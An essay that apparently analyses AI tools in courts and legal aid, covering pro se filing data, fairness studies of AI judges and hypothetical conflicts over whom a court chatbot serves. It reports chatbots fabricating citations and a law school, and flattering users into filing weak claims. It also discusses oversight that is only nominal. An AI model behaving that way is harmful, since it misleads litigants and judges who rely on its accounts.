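*A Summer of Site Visits* (Frank, 2026) describes the Litigant Portal, which the nonprofit Free Law Project is building with other courts, in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota, to help people with the forms themselves. Users can follow a series of buttons or ask an AI assistant that draws on the same court-provided content. Court experts can check every branch of the buttons before anyone uses them, but they cannot check the assistant's answer to every question someone might type.

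Frank visited the courts to see what happens when somebody arrives with the wrong form, a nearly dead phone and a hearing in 20 minutes, which a diagram of the rules does not show. That person needs the right form quickly, and the court wants them to have it. For many of the questions a court's chatbot gets, the interests of the court and the litigant probably don't conflict.

### Legal-aid tools and the people they turn away

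A legal-aid lawyer could tell the daughter whether to challenge the will, if the lawyer's organisation took her case. According to *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (Chien and Kim, 2025), low-income Americans lack adequate legal help for 90% of their civil legal problems, so legal-aid organisations have to ration what they offer.

In 2024, Chien and Kim released a first draft of what they believed was the first field study of lawyers using generative AI. They surveyed 202 legal-aid professionals, then gave 91 people access to paid AI tools for one to two months. Some of the 91, chosen at random, also got extra support, including office hours and examples of how colleagues used the tools. Chien and Kim report that 90% of participants said they had become more productive. But only a quarter reported a "medium to high" increase, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing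 Justice Gap*, so most of the gains were probably small.

Participants judged their own productivity. Everyone in the trial had the AI tools, so the random assignment could test the value of the extra support but not of the AI itself. The figures also don't show whether clients got better help. The models used are now more than two years old, so today's tools may well save more time.

Even if AI saved lawyers a lot of time, many people would still be without one. Suppose an office has 3,000 hours a year, spends ten on each case and receives 1,000 requests. It can take 300 cases. If AI cuts the time per case by 20%, it can take 375 and must still refuse 625. Scheree Gilchrist of Legal Aid of North Carolina, which has 200 attorneys, says in LawNext's *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025) that her field will never "lawyer" itself out of the shortage.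 Chien and Kim think that tools that legal-aid lawyers direct, including bots for the public, may extend help much further than giving AI to the lawyers.

The People's Law School in British Columbia developed the chatbot Beagle+ to guide people through everyday legal problems, according to Thomson Reuters' *Chatbots for justice*. Thomson Reuters also reports 99% accuracy in legal conversations, apparently for the same chatbot. This is encouraging, but the figure means little unless we know who graded the answers and whether incomplete answers counted as correct. Even at 99% accuracy, about 100 of every 10,000 conversations would contain a mistake.

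Texas Bar Practice's *AI and Access to Justice* describes a Tennessee legal-aid society that used ChatGPT to read anonymised criminal histories and flag charges that its clients could have removed from their records. The results went into a spreadsheet and then into software that prepares documents. The task suits AI because the same rules apply to many records. A lawyer or the court can reject a petition based on a wrongly flagged charge, but if the model overlooks a charge, the client may never find out that they could have cleared it. The society would therefore learn more from checking a sample of the unflagged charges than from checking the flagged ones.

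Legal-aid organisations have adopted AI quickly. *88% of Legal Aid Professionals See AI as Key*, Everlaw's survey of 112 legal-aid professionals, found that 74% of organisations were already using it, about twice the rate in the wider profession. Everlaw sells legal software, and the figure does not measure results.

Rationing can also give a legal-aid office a conflict of interest similar to a court's. If the office in the example used AI to choose which 375 requests to accept, and its funders counted closed cases, it would have a reason to prefer short, easy ones. It might turn away a tenant with a complicated eviction and help three people with simple forms instead. The tenant is not yet a client, so the office's duty of loyalty to its clients would offer little protection. Helping three people instead of one may still be the right decision, but the office should make it openly and not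 leave it to the tool's settings.

### Public defenders and parity with prosecutors

Clark (2026), in *Parity in Practice*, a white paper for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, argues that public defenders have an ethical duty to use AI. Defenders have too little time for too many clients, and prosecutors have begun to use AI to manage evidence, to speed up its exchange before trial and to review old convictions and sentences. Clark reasons that because American criminal trials depend on each side testing the other's case, a defender who falls behind may represent clients less well than the Constitution and professional ethics require.

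The argument is strongest when there is too much evidence for a person to review. If a prosecutor's software can search 300 hours of police video overnight and the defender has time to watch only six, the defender may miss footage that helps the client. Clark adds that many defenders lack the money and expertise to challenge the software prosecutors rely on, and that judges have largely allowed such software even when nobody can easily explain how it works.

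Defenders need an equal chance of finding the important evidence, not necessarily the same tools as prosecutors. AI, an investigator or fewer clients might give them that chance. According to Vanderbilt University research cited by Clark, it is "often unclear how accurately and fairly" prosecutors' tools work, so defenders have reason to test such tools before copying them, and need the means to contest them in court. A model like the one Abrams and Choi trained to identify illegal police stops would be useful because a lawyer can check each stop it flags.

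Prosecutors and defence lawyers have both made serious mistakes with AI. Clark describes a California prosecutor's brief, allegedly written with AI, that misrepresented the law while asking a court to keep somebody in jail. A defence lawyer before the Illinois Supreme Court had to explain inaccurate descriptions of cases and admitted using the chatbot Grok to research a key issue. By January 6, 2026, a researcher had counted at least 500 American cases in which a court issued a warning or penalty over false AI-generated content.

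Clark wants defenders to adopt written AI policies within a year, choose affordable tools and train their staff. Nearly two dozen jurisdictions now require lawyers to disclose their use of AI in documents, verify the contents, or both. These rules are stricter than the policy for judges in Los Angeles, which requires disclosure only when AI wrote the whole document.

Cost could still prevent parity. Clark cites the concern that the best legal AI may be available only to large firms and wealthy clients. Public defenders would then be at a disadvantage to both private defence lawyers and prosecutors.

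### More people suing without a lawyer

Most people who cannot get a lawyer can use a chatbot without waiting for a court or legal-aid office to build one. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented litigant rose from about 11% in 2005 to 2022 to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The number of cases with a self-represented litigant rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, and eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) counts another 29,323 in 2026 up to May.

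The increase came almost entirely from plaintiffs. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff averaged 19,705 a year from 2015 to 2022 and reached 39,167 in 2025. Cases with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. General chatbots seem to have helped people start lawsuits much more than answer them, at least in federal court. Most debt cases are in state courts, but there too, a debtor who doesn't know about a lawsuit has no reason to ask a chatbot about it.

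Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model why cheaper drafting would have this effect. A person has a claim worth v if it succeeds. A lawyer costs p and wins with probability π_L. Somebody acting alone wins with the lower probability π_S, and has to put in work that they would pay d to avoid. AI reduces that work by a fraction a. Suing alone is then the best choice when:

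(1 − a)d / π_S ≤ v ≤ (p − (1 − a)d) / (π_L − π_S)

Below the first limit, the claim is not worth the work. Above the second, a lawyer's better odds are worth the fee.

Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person suing alone puts in $2,000 worth of work and wins 20% of the time. Without AI, it makes sense to sue alone over a claim worth between $10,000 and $20,000. If AI halves the work, that range widens to between $5,000 and $22,500. Some people who would have given up now sue alone, as do a few who would have hired a lawyer. The number of self-represented cases rises even though nobody's chance of winning alone has improved.

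The pattern of cases fits this account. Zhang and colleagues found that self-representation rose from 26% to 38% of civil rights cases, where the plaintiff has to write a complaint, but hardly changed in intellectual property cases. It did not rise in California's small claims courts, where people fill in a one-page form and lawyers are not allowed to appear. Self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more in other cases than in prisoners' cases in the same 89 federal districts, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends. Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, which publishes tests of legal AI, but these results come from court records, not the company's tests.

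A few determined groups can also change a court's workload. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) reports that people without lawyers filed about 45 cases a year in Vermont's federal court before 2022 and over 1,100 in 2024. Kim links the increase to a Reddit post that told immigrants how to sue to make a government agency process their delayed applications faster, by drafting the papers with Microsoft Copilot and paying a lawyer $150 to polish them. The post appeared in December 2024, so it cannot explain most of that year's rise, though similar advice may have circulated earlier.

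Shah and Levy also looked for AI-written text in the complaints themselves. They ran 200 random complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share then rose each year, from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. These figures include complaints by lawyers. The rate among people without lawyers could be higher, because the archive that supplied the documents underrepresents their cases.

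Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors like Pangram are unreliable and may wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers. Pangram raised only one false alarm in 800 older complaints, which is fairly good evidence that it works on legal writing. But lawyers probably wrote most of those complaints, so the result doesn't show how well Pangram handles writing by non-native speakers. The response also notes that detectors miss paraphrased AI text. If so, the true share is above 18%.

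Its other objection is that more people may be going to court alone because they are poorer. Household debt has risen, and people who fall behind get sued. But that would mainly add defendants, and the growth was in plaintiffs. A better alternative explanation is that federal agencies cut back enforcement in 2025. By October the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, which may have left people to sue for themselves. The comparison with prisoners cannot rule this out, because the change would mostly affect people outside prison. But self-represented cases had already reached 14.5% of the total in fiscal 2024, before the cutbacks. AI therefore probably explains much of the rise, but perhaps not all of it.

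### Clearer filings, similar results

Some judges say AI has made these filings easier to understand. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, told Kim that she was seeing better-drafted papers and could get through AI-drafted motions faster than motions people wrote themselves. Vera Scanlon, a magistrate judge in New York, has also seen "better pleadings", but described a response that seemed sensible until she found that it cited nonexistent cases (Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*). Shah and Levy did not measure clarity, so the evidence that AI improves it comes from the experience of individual judges.

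Shah and Levy measured results and found little change. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before the spread of AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, other losses fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins stayed below 1%. The Georgetown response suggests that fewer losses and more settlements may be an improvement, but dismissals rose by as much as settlements, and a plaintiff whose case is dismissed usually gets nothing. These figures exclude cases that lasted longer than 180 days, which might have gone differently.

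*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints that looked AI-written with others from the same period. It flagged complaints using a measure that combined even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and words that AI models overuse. The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged ones and 8.4% of the others, but this difference could easily be chance because only 47 flagged cases got that far.

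AI did not necessarily make those complaints worse. People with weak claims may be more likely to need help writing them, and some of the unflagged plaintiffs probably used AI in ways the measure could not detect. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots are better at writing fluent, well-cited prose than at setting out the particular facts a valid claim needs. By agreeing with users, chatbots may also encourage them to file weak claims.

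Bad predictions can be expensive. In the earlier example, suppose a chatbot convinces somebody with a $40,000 claim that they have a 40% chance of winning alone, when the real chance is 20%. Suing alone with AI's help would seem to be worth $15,000 on average after $1,000 of work, slightly more than the $14,000 they could expect with a lawyer, but it would really be worth $7,000. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told Kim about a plaintiff who had slipped in a shop and demanded $700,000, apparently on ChatGPT's advice. Goddard explained why the figure was wrong and suggested a lower one.

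Still, more people are getting something from the courts. Quick settlements in self-represented cases rose from about 390 to over 900 a quarter, and some of those plaintiffs would probably never have sued without AI. Cohen-Sasson says a hearing can matter to people even if they lose. This point is easier to accept when the person knew their chances before filing.

### How more filings add to the pressure for court automation

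Each new lawsuit also gives the court more to do. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, such as motions, responses and orders, in the first 180 days of a case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more entries per court than before AI. Each case had 38% more entries, so the number of cases must have risen by about 87% (2.58 / 1.38 ≈ 1.87). Cases with lawyers on both sides also had 23% more entries each. Clearer motions take less time to read, but courts now receive many more of them.

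Total federal civil filings in fiscal 2025 were 14.4% above the pre-AI average, and self-represented cases made up 59% of the increase. With that increase, a court that had been keeping up with its filings would see its clearance rate fall from 100% to about 87% if it closed no more cases than before. So far, self-represented cases are taking about as long as they used to, which suggests that judges are getting through more of them. Israeli judges examined small claims more closely after their caseloads fell by about 14%. Federal judges have had an increase of about that size, so it is reasonable to worry that they are taking less care, although Shah and Levy did not measure this.

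Only Congress can add federal judgeships, and it has added few since 1990. Shah and Levy therefore suggest letting judges use more AI, sending simple cases to magistrate judges, or even creating a lower court that sorts the simplest cases mostly with AI. English courts face a similar choice. Richard Dawson, an adviser to law firms, told the Law Gazette that courts were using AI to clear their backlog while litigants filed large numbers of AI-written documents.

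Automated sorting of self-represented plaintiffs' cases would be risky because most of these plaintiffs lose. In federal court, they lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. A tool that recommended rejecting every one of their cases would have closed cases very quickly and matched the courts' decisions 96% of the time, but it would have missed every successful claim. A court that tried AI sorting would need to report what share of the good claims it kept, since overall accuracy would reflect almost none of that.

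### Whom the limit on advice protects

A court that refuses to give advice avoids blame for bad advice. If AVA wrongly told the daughter to challenge her father's will, she could show the court the transcript. If it gives no advice and she gives up a good case, the court will probably never hear about it. The refusal also affects the two sides differently when only one can afford a lawyer.

Somebody whom AVA turns away can still get advice from ChatGPT, which may predict what their case is worth and be badly wrong. A court chatbot that may not make predictions cannot correct the mistake the way Goddard did. It is also unclear who is responsible for a general chatbot's legal advice. Nippon Life, an insurer, has sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT practised law without a licence when it helped a woman reopen a case she had settled. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a person and does not practise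 law, and the case was still pending in June 2026, according to Kim.

These are good reasons to get people better advice, but not to have the court provide it. If AVA told the daughter that her challenge was strong, her brother could fairly suspect that the court had made up its mind before hearing him. Advising him as well would not solve the problem, because AVA could not advance the interests of both siblings against each other, just as a court chatbot could not do this for both a debtor and a debt buyer. As a judge handling settlement talks, Goddard could tell a plaintiff that a demand was too high because assessing claims was part of her job. A chatbot that has only one person's account is much less able to assess a claim.

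The objection succeeds against refusals that neutrality does not require, such as AVA's refusal to look at a completed form. It also shows that a court that declines to advise people should choose carefully where it refers them. Chien and Kim suggest certifying good legal-aid bots with a "seal of approval" and creating regulatory sandboxes, which let organisations try, under supervision, services that the usual rules might forbid. If such bots were available, AVA could refer the daughter and the son to separate advisers.

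AVA invented a law school when someone asked where to get legal help. That may be the most important question for a chatbot to answer correctly if it cannot give legal advice. The Alaska court already has the transcripts, so it could count how often AVA declines to help and how often it then names a real organisation that can.

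## What litigants and the public say they want

Courts have clear reasons to want speed. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), a survey of state court professionals, describes rising workloads and growing staff shortages. It is harder to establish whether litigants would prefer slower, more individual treatment. People who have been to court seem to care a great deal about how it treated them. But they usually can't see how carefully somebody read their file, so their answers are better evidence of whether they felt heard than of whether the court got the facts right.

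### Being heard as well as winning

In the early 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker ran laboratory experiments in which people took part in staged disputes. In some disputes each side presented its own evidence, while in others the decision-maker ran the investigation. Their book *Procedural Justice* (1975) reported that people thought the first procedure fairer, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people will let someone else make the decision if they can control how their own case is presented.

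Their explanation was that people want to present their evidence because doing so helps to produce a fair result. *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), by Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, adds that when an authority listens politely, people learn that it takes them seriously, which they value for its own sake. An experiment that Lind published with Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley in 1990 supports both explanations. Students who could give their opinion about a task before the experimenter set its goal thought the procedure fairest. Those who could speak only afterwards thought it less fair, but still fairer than did those who never got to speak.

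If people want to be heard because it makes decisions more accurate, they would probably accept an accurate AI tool that takes account of what they say. But if they want to be heard because it shows that a person in authority respects them, software may not be able to give them that.

Courts have their own reason to care about this, since Tyler also found that people are more willing to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair.

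### What people with injury claims preferred

*The Perception of Justice* (Lind, MacCoun and colleagues, 1989) studied plaintiffs and defendants in fairly small personal injury cases in three American state courts. Some had a trial, and others had a court-arranged arbitration hearing, which is usually shorter and less formal, or a settlement conference, in which a judge helps the two sides negotiate. Litigants viewed trials and arbitration hearings more favourably than settlement conferences. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a journal article on the same subject, reports that they also thought trials and arbitration hearings fairer than settlements the parties reached by themselves, apparently because their case was treated with more respect at a hearing.

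Lind and colleagues concluded that courts would probably satisfy litigants more by changing the tone of the process than by cutting costs or delay. They also warned courts not to save time by sacrificing things litigants valued more. The findings are fairly strong evidence that litigants want individual treatment, because the people studied had real cases. But they were also happy with arbitration, so they may simply have wanted somebody to listen to them, which doesn't have to take long. People who settled may also have differed from those who had a hearing, so the procedure may not explain all of the difference in their views.

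Shestowsky later surveyed 335 litigants in California, Oregon and Utah soon after their cases were filed, and interviewed them within three weeks of the cases ending, according to the Resolution Systems Institute. Earlier reports from this research found that litigants preferred mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides reach their own agreement. Mediation lets people talk and can be quicker than a trial, so the preference doesn't show which of these the litigants wanted. Many litigants did not know which procedures the court offered, and they were most likely to choose one on their lawyer's advice. A court chatbot could list the options for people without a lawyer.

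### Human judges and AI judges

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether people think an AI judge is less fair than a human one. The study gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man who sought either a refund for a camera, bail on a drug charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and who always lost. The versions differed in whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker had weighed the facts. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

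They rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower on average. The gap was not clearly larger for the prison sentence than for the camera, although a smudged lens seems much easier to leave to software. In a second experiment, with 5,086 participants and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues also asked participants how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood Smith's perspective, and whether Smith would have felt he had a good chance to make his case. By their estimate, doubts about accuracy explained 29% of the gap, doubts about thoroughness 27%, doubts about understanding 12%, and doubts about the chance to speak only 2%. Participants seem to have worried mainly that the algorithm would get the answer wrong, which fits Thibaut and Walker's practical explanation. If so, the gap should shrink as people see AI make accurate decisions.

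These percentages are valid only if nothing unmeasured influenced both the fairness ratings and the other answers, which nobody can verify. Smith was equally likely to have a hearing whether a person or an algorithm decided his case, so the 2% shows only that participants did not think an algorithm took away his chance to speak, not that being heard is unimportant.

### What a hearing or an explanation changes

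In the bail experiment, a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points, and a decision that people could understand raised it by 0.30. Together these effects are about as large as the gap in ratings between the human judge and the algorithm, so participants thought an algorithm that offered both was about as fair as a human judge who offered neither.

At his hearing before the algorithm, Smith talked to a computer that transcribed his speech. This hearing raised the rating by 0.23 points, compared with 0.36 for a hearing before a human judge. The difference could be due to chance, but there was a difference in the same direction in the first experiment, so people may value a hearing before software somewhat less than one before a judge.

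Human judges who hear people and explain their decisions still got the highest ratings. These results therefore support AI judges with hearings mainly where a court can afford only a poor human procedure, as may be true of uncontested debt cases.

The content of an explanation also affects how fair a decision seems. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, found that reasons tailored to the individual improved the perceived fairness of automated public decisions more than human ones, largely closing the gap between the two.

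Suppose a court rejects a debtor's argument that the creditor sued too late. She has nothing to check if the court tells her only that her defence does not meet the legal requirements, but if it tells her that the creditor's records show a payment on 3 March 2024, she can reply that she never made it.

Explanations can also mislead. In the bail experiment, the decision that people could follow came from a flowchart that anyone could work through again with different facts. A language model's written reasons don't guarantee that its decision can be retraced in this way. A litigant who feels fairly treated may also see no reason to appeal a wrong decision. Robert MacCoun, who worked on the injury study, later called procedural fairness a "double-edged sword", partly because authorities can use it to make people content with bad results.

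### AI with a human judge in charge

Courts are more likely to give a judge an AI assistant than to replace the judge. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested a third arrangement, in which a human judge considers an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, this arrangement eliminated the fairness gap, even when the judge hardly scrutinised the recommendation.

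An earlier experiment on government decisions had a similar result. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) found that people rated decisions made by a machine alone as the least fair and those with a lot of human involvement as the fairest. But people rated decisions with only a little human involvement as fair as those made entirely by a person.

Public approval of human oversight may reassure courts, but it should worry litigants. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a bad automated process look legitimate. If a staff attorney in Los Angeles spent 30 seconds approving an AI recommendation to enter judgment on an expired debt, the public might consider that as fair as a careful review. Public approval therefore doesn't show whether a court's staff are catching the AI's mistakes. The court would have to test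 that directly, for instance by planting errors.

In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (2025), Fine, Berthelot and Marsh found that even a judge who stays in charge may lose some respect by using AI. They gave 1,800 Americans a story about a judge making a bail or sentencing decision. Participants rated the judge and described what they had read by choosing from positive words, such as "honesty", and negative words, such as "biased". The last column of the table shows the average number of positive words chosen minus the average number of negative ones.

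| How the judge decided | Procedural justice (1 to 5) | Legitimacy (1 to 5) | Positive minus negative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own expertise only | 3.44 | 3.32 | 7.20 |
| Own expertise and an AI tool | 3.35 | 3.24 | 5.59 |
| AI tool only | 3.21 | 3.14 | 1.41 |

The ratings fell only slightly when the judge used AI as an aid, but they may understate the effect. Three of the four questions behind the procedural justice score asked about judges in general, and one story is unlikely to change somebody's view of all judges. The words participants chose to describe the story itself changed much more. The results of the two sets of experiments differ on whether using an AI aid lowers people's opinion of a judge, but in both, people liked it least when the AI decided alone.

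Black participants in the 2025 experiment gave judges slightly higher ratings for procedural justice than white or Hispanic participants did. Fine and colleagues suggest that Black participants may see AI as a limit on biased discretion, but the difference is an average across all the stories, including those without AI, and the overall test of whether race changed the effect of AI was not statistically significant.

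*Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Tinbergen Institute, 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 research with more than 4,800 observations, provides better evidence. It found that the fairness gap between human and AI judges was significantly smaller among Black participants than among white ones. In the final version, putting a human in charge closed the gap completely for white and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. Perhaps people who distrust judges are less reassured when a judge supervises the software.

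### Polls of the public and of people without lawyers

Public support for AI in courts depends on the task. The public "overwhelmingly supports" AI tools that translate documents, simplify legal language and improve access, according to the National Center for State Courts' *State of the State Courts* (2024). In the same poll, 60% favoured letting trained legal professionals handle straightforward legal matters, so many people evidently want more help and would accept it from someone who isn't a lawyer.

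The public is less comfortable when software is used to judge people. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 42% of Americans found it acceptable to use an algorithm to assess the risk posed by people up for parole, while 56% did not. Far more people have used AI since then, but the review also describes a 2024 study by Kim and Peng that still found a general aversion to AI judicial decisions.

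Canada's National Self-Represented Litigants Project asks people without lawyers about AI in its intake survey. Slaw's *The Inevitability of AI in Court* reports that very early data suggest they are generally cautious about tools like ChatGPT because of the tools' reputation for mistakes. The column gives no figures, and people who contact a support project may not be typical. The column also predicts that many will use AI anyway because they are desperate to compete on more equal terms with a side that has a lawyer.

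One reader replied to the column by describing their use of several AI tools during a two-day family trial. The reader complained that Google's NotebookLM lacked "sympathy and loyalty" and had supported the other side, but also found it useful for analysing the other side's strengths. A single anonymous comment proves little, but it illustrates a difficulty with asking litigants what they want, since they may want a tool that agrees with them even if one that doesn't would prepare them better.

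The column also mentions judges who declined to read self-represented litigants' submissions because AI had generated them. This saves the court time, but it leaves those litigants unheard, regardless of how they wrote their submissions.

### Litigants who may put speed first

Defendants in jail provide the clearest evidence that some people choose speed. The Harris County research found that being held before trial makes people more likely to plead guilty. But a man who pleads guilty to go home may still care whether anyone examines his case, and he might well choose a careful hearing if he could wait for it at home.

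Creditors probably put speed first more often than individual litigants do. A debt buyer with thousands of claims gains little from telling its story to a judge, and a company has less reason than a person to care about respectful treatment. This is an inference from creditors' interests, since the injury study covered individual plaintiffs and defendants. A creditor may still want more care when the debtor contests the claim and the evidence is complicated.

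In small claims, whether a hearing is better for a litigant than a quick decision on the papers can depend on the amount at stake. Suppose a hearing would cost a plaintiff $150 in lost wages and raise her chance of winning from 60% to 80%. On a $300 claim, the hearing would add an average of $60 to what she wins, so she would be better off with a decision on the papers. On a $3,000 claim, it would add $600, which is more than she would lose in wages. The Israeli judges whose caseloads fell heard more witnesses and awarded plaintiffs more, so some people with small claims gain from a slower process.

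A court could let litigants make this choice, by offering a quick decision on the papers and a hearing to anyone who asks.

### Whose views the surveys miss

Most of the evidence on AI judges comes from people who read about a stranger's case and did not risk jail themselves if the algorithm was wrong. The bail story also described the decision-maker as highly accurate, whether it was a person or a machine. Because Smith always lost, the experiments can't show what people think of an AI judge that decides in their favour.

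Experience of the courts may change people's opinions of algorithms. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reports that people who had attended a bail hearing judged the fairness of algorithms that used certain information differently from people who had not. A court should therefore be careful about using a general poll to decide what defendants would accept.

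Studies of real litigants avoid this problem but often miss people who never took part in their own case. Suppose a creditor sues 1,000 people and 60 respond. If the court surveys only those 60, and 45 of them say it treated them fairly, it can report 75% satisfaction without knowing what the other 940 think. Some of them may owe the money and prefer to be left alone, and others may not know they lost.

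Research on being heard also gives these people little help, because a hearing is useless to somebody who doesn't know about it.

To learn what debtors who don't appear in court want, a court could pick 200 default judgments at random and have someone phone or visit the defendants, since a letter might not reach them, just as the first may not have. The interviewer could ask whether they knew about the lawsuit, whether they recognised the debt and what they would have told the judge.

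## How an assistant should act in particular conflicts

An AI tool could serve the court that deploys it, the person using it, the court's legal purpose, or the deployer within limits. These four answers often lead to the same action. The five hypothetical cases below show where they differ and how much weight the deployer's instructions should carry when they do.

### A tenant asks whether to settle

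A landlord is suing to evict a tenant over $2,400 in unpaid rent. On the morning of the hearing, the landlord's lawyer offers to drop the rent claim if the tenant leaves within 30 days. The court would like her to sign because the agreement would close the case without a hearing. She asks the court's chatbot whether to sign, and mentions that the heating has been broken since November. In many American states, serious disrepair can be a defence to a claim for unpaid rent.

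A chatbot that simply obeyed the court would recommend that the tenant sign if the court had told it to encourage settlements. One that acted as her loyal adviser would compare the offer with her chances at the hearing, and might suggest asking for better terms because of the heating. One that served the court's legal purpose would explain what she would give up by signing and leave the choice to her. The AI developers' rules lead to much the same answer, since a court may forbid its chatbot to give advice but may not use it against the tenant.

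On all four views, the chatbot should describe the agreement accurately. Even someone who favours obeying the court cannot want it to tell the litigant that she has to sign, because the law entitles her to a hearing. The four views differ on whether the chatbot should recommend anything. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Outline of Issues* (2026), a discussion paper on AI and people without lawyers, warns that a tool designed to optimise outcomes "might steer a litigant toward settlement" even if that person would choose to fight if fully informed. The paper suggests presenting the options and explaining the trade-offs.

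That is the best answer here, because it keeps the court neutral and still gives the tenant what she needs to decide. The chatbot should tell her that signing ends her chance of a hearing, that she can ask the judge for time to read the agreement, and that disrepair sometimes matters in eviction cases. It should mention disrepair even to tenants who don't bring it up, and give landlords the same information. It should then put her in touch with a legal-aid lawyer or the court's self-help desk, because, as the Colorado outline says, "A disclaimer is not an effective referral."

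Similar conflicts can arise before anyone goes to court. Britain's Ministry of Justice is developing a chatbot to help separated parents resolve disputes about arrangements for their children. Most parents would probably be glad to avoid a hearing, but a parent who is afraid of the other may need a judge. The chatbot should therefore ask about safety before it discusses an agreement.

### A document is missing from a default request

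On the last working day of the month, a debt buyer asks for a default judgment. Its 55-page file contains no record that it bought the debt. The court's file checker detects this, and the staff attorney has 40 more files to review.

The four views nearly agree here. California forbids a default judgment without the required records, and neither the attorney nor the court should want an unlawful one. The views differ only if an administrator has switched off the check for these records to save time. An obedient tool would then report nothing, while a tool that served the court's legal purpose would still report that records were missing. The developers' rules would at least have the tool say that it had not checked who owned the debt. But if the tool has already noticed the missing records, that statement would be false, so it should report what it found.

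The tool may have overlooked the document, so it should say only that it found no record of the sale, list the pages it searched, and leave the attorney to look. In the Los Angeles trial, Worledge and colleagues found that students caught only three of the six defects in the chain of ownership, with or without the assistant. Even with it, only about a fifth of their rejections on this ground were correct. The Daily Journal's *Can AI reduce the work it creates* similarly argues that a court should be able to see what the system reviewed, which rule it applied, and why it did or did not flag an issue.

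The trial's website also marked any remaining requirements as satisfied if a student ran out of time, and a court should not copy this setting. In a court, running out of time would then lead to a finding against the debtor. The tool should instead mark those requirements as unchecked and show this to the judge.

The debtor needs this protection partly because developers build most assistants around one person. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) notes that standard chat formats have a single "user" role and that training optimises the model's response to that user. Because nobody in the conversation represents the debtor, a court can instruct its file checker to look for reasons to refuse each request as well as reasons to grant it.

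### A judge asks for a summary of a prisoner's petition

A prisoner sends the court a 40-page handwritten petition to overturn his conviction. He spends most of it complaining about the trial judge and the prison food. On page 31, he writes that his lawyer never told him about a plea offer. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the Supreme Court held that defence lawyers have a duty to pass on formal offers that may benefit the client, so that sentence could matter more than the rest of the petition. The court has instructed its drafting tool to summarise petitions in 200 words.

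A tool that only followed instructions would keep to 200 words, and might use them on the complaints that fill the most pages. A tool that served its user would aim to inform the judge. Only a tool that served the prisoner would turn the sentence into the strongest possible legal argument. A tool that served the court's legal purpose would look for every claim, however badly the prisoner had expressed it. In *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), the Supreme Court said that courts should hold a complaint written by a prisoner himself to less strict standards than one written by a lawyer. Under the developers' rules, the tool could follow the word limit but would have to say what it had left out.

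Whichever of these views is right, the judge needs an accurate summary. The tool should not rewrite the prisoner's argument, because the judge would then be considering the tool's case instead of the prisoner's. It should list every possible ground with its page number, quote the prisoner's words on each, and note any passages it could not read, but it should not recommend an outcome. If the grounds don't fit into 200 words, it should exceed the limit or say how many it has omitted.

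The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), are stricter. They require judges to verify that a summary matches the original. In cases that involve taking away someone's liberty, they limit generative AI to "technical support functions", but do not specify whether these include summaries. A judge who has to read all 40 pages to verify a summary will save little time. A typed copy with the possible claims highlighted might help more, and would keep the prisoner's own words in front of the judge.

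### A detained defendant asks about a plea offer

Suppose the innocent man from the earlier example, who is in jail on a theft charge, can use the court's assistant on a tablet. The prosecutor has offered him a sentence of time served, and the offer expires at five o'clock. He asks the assistant whether to accept it.

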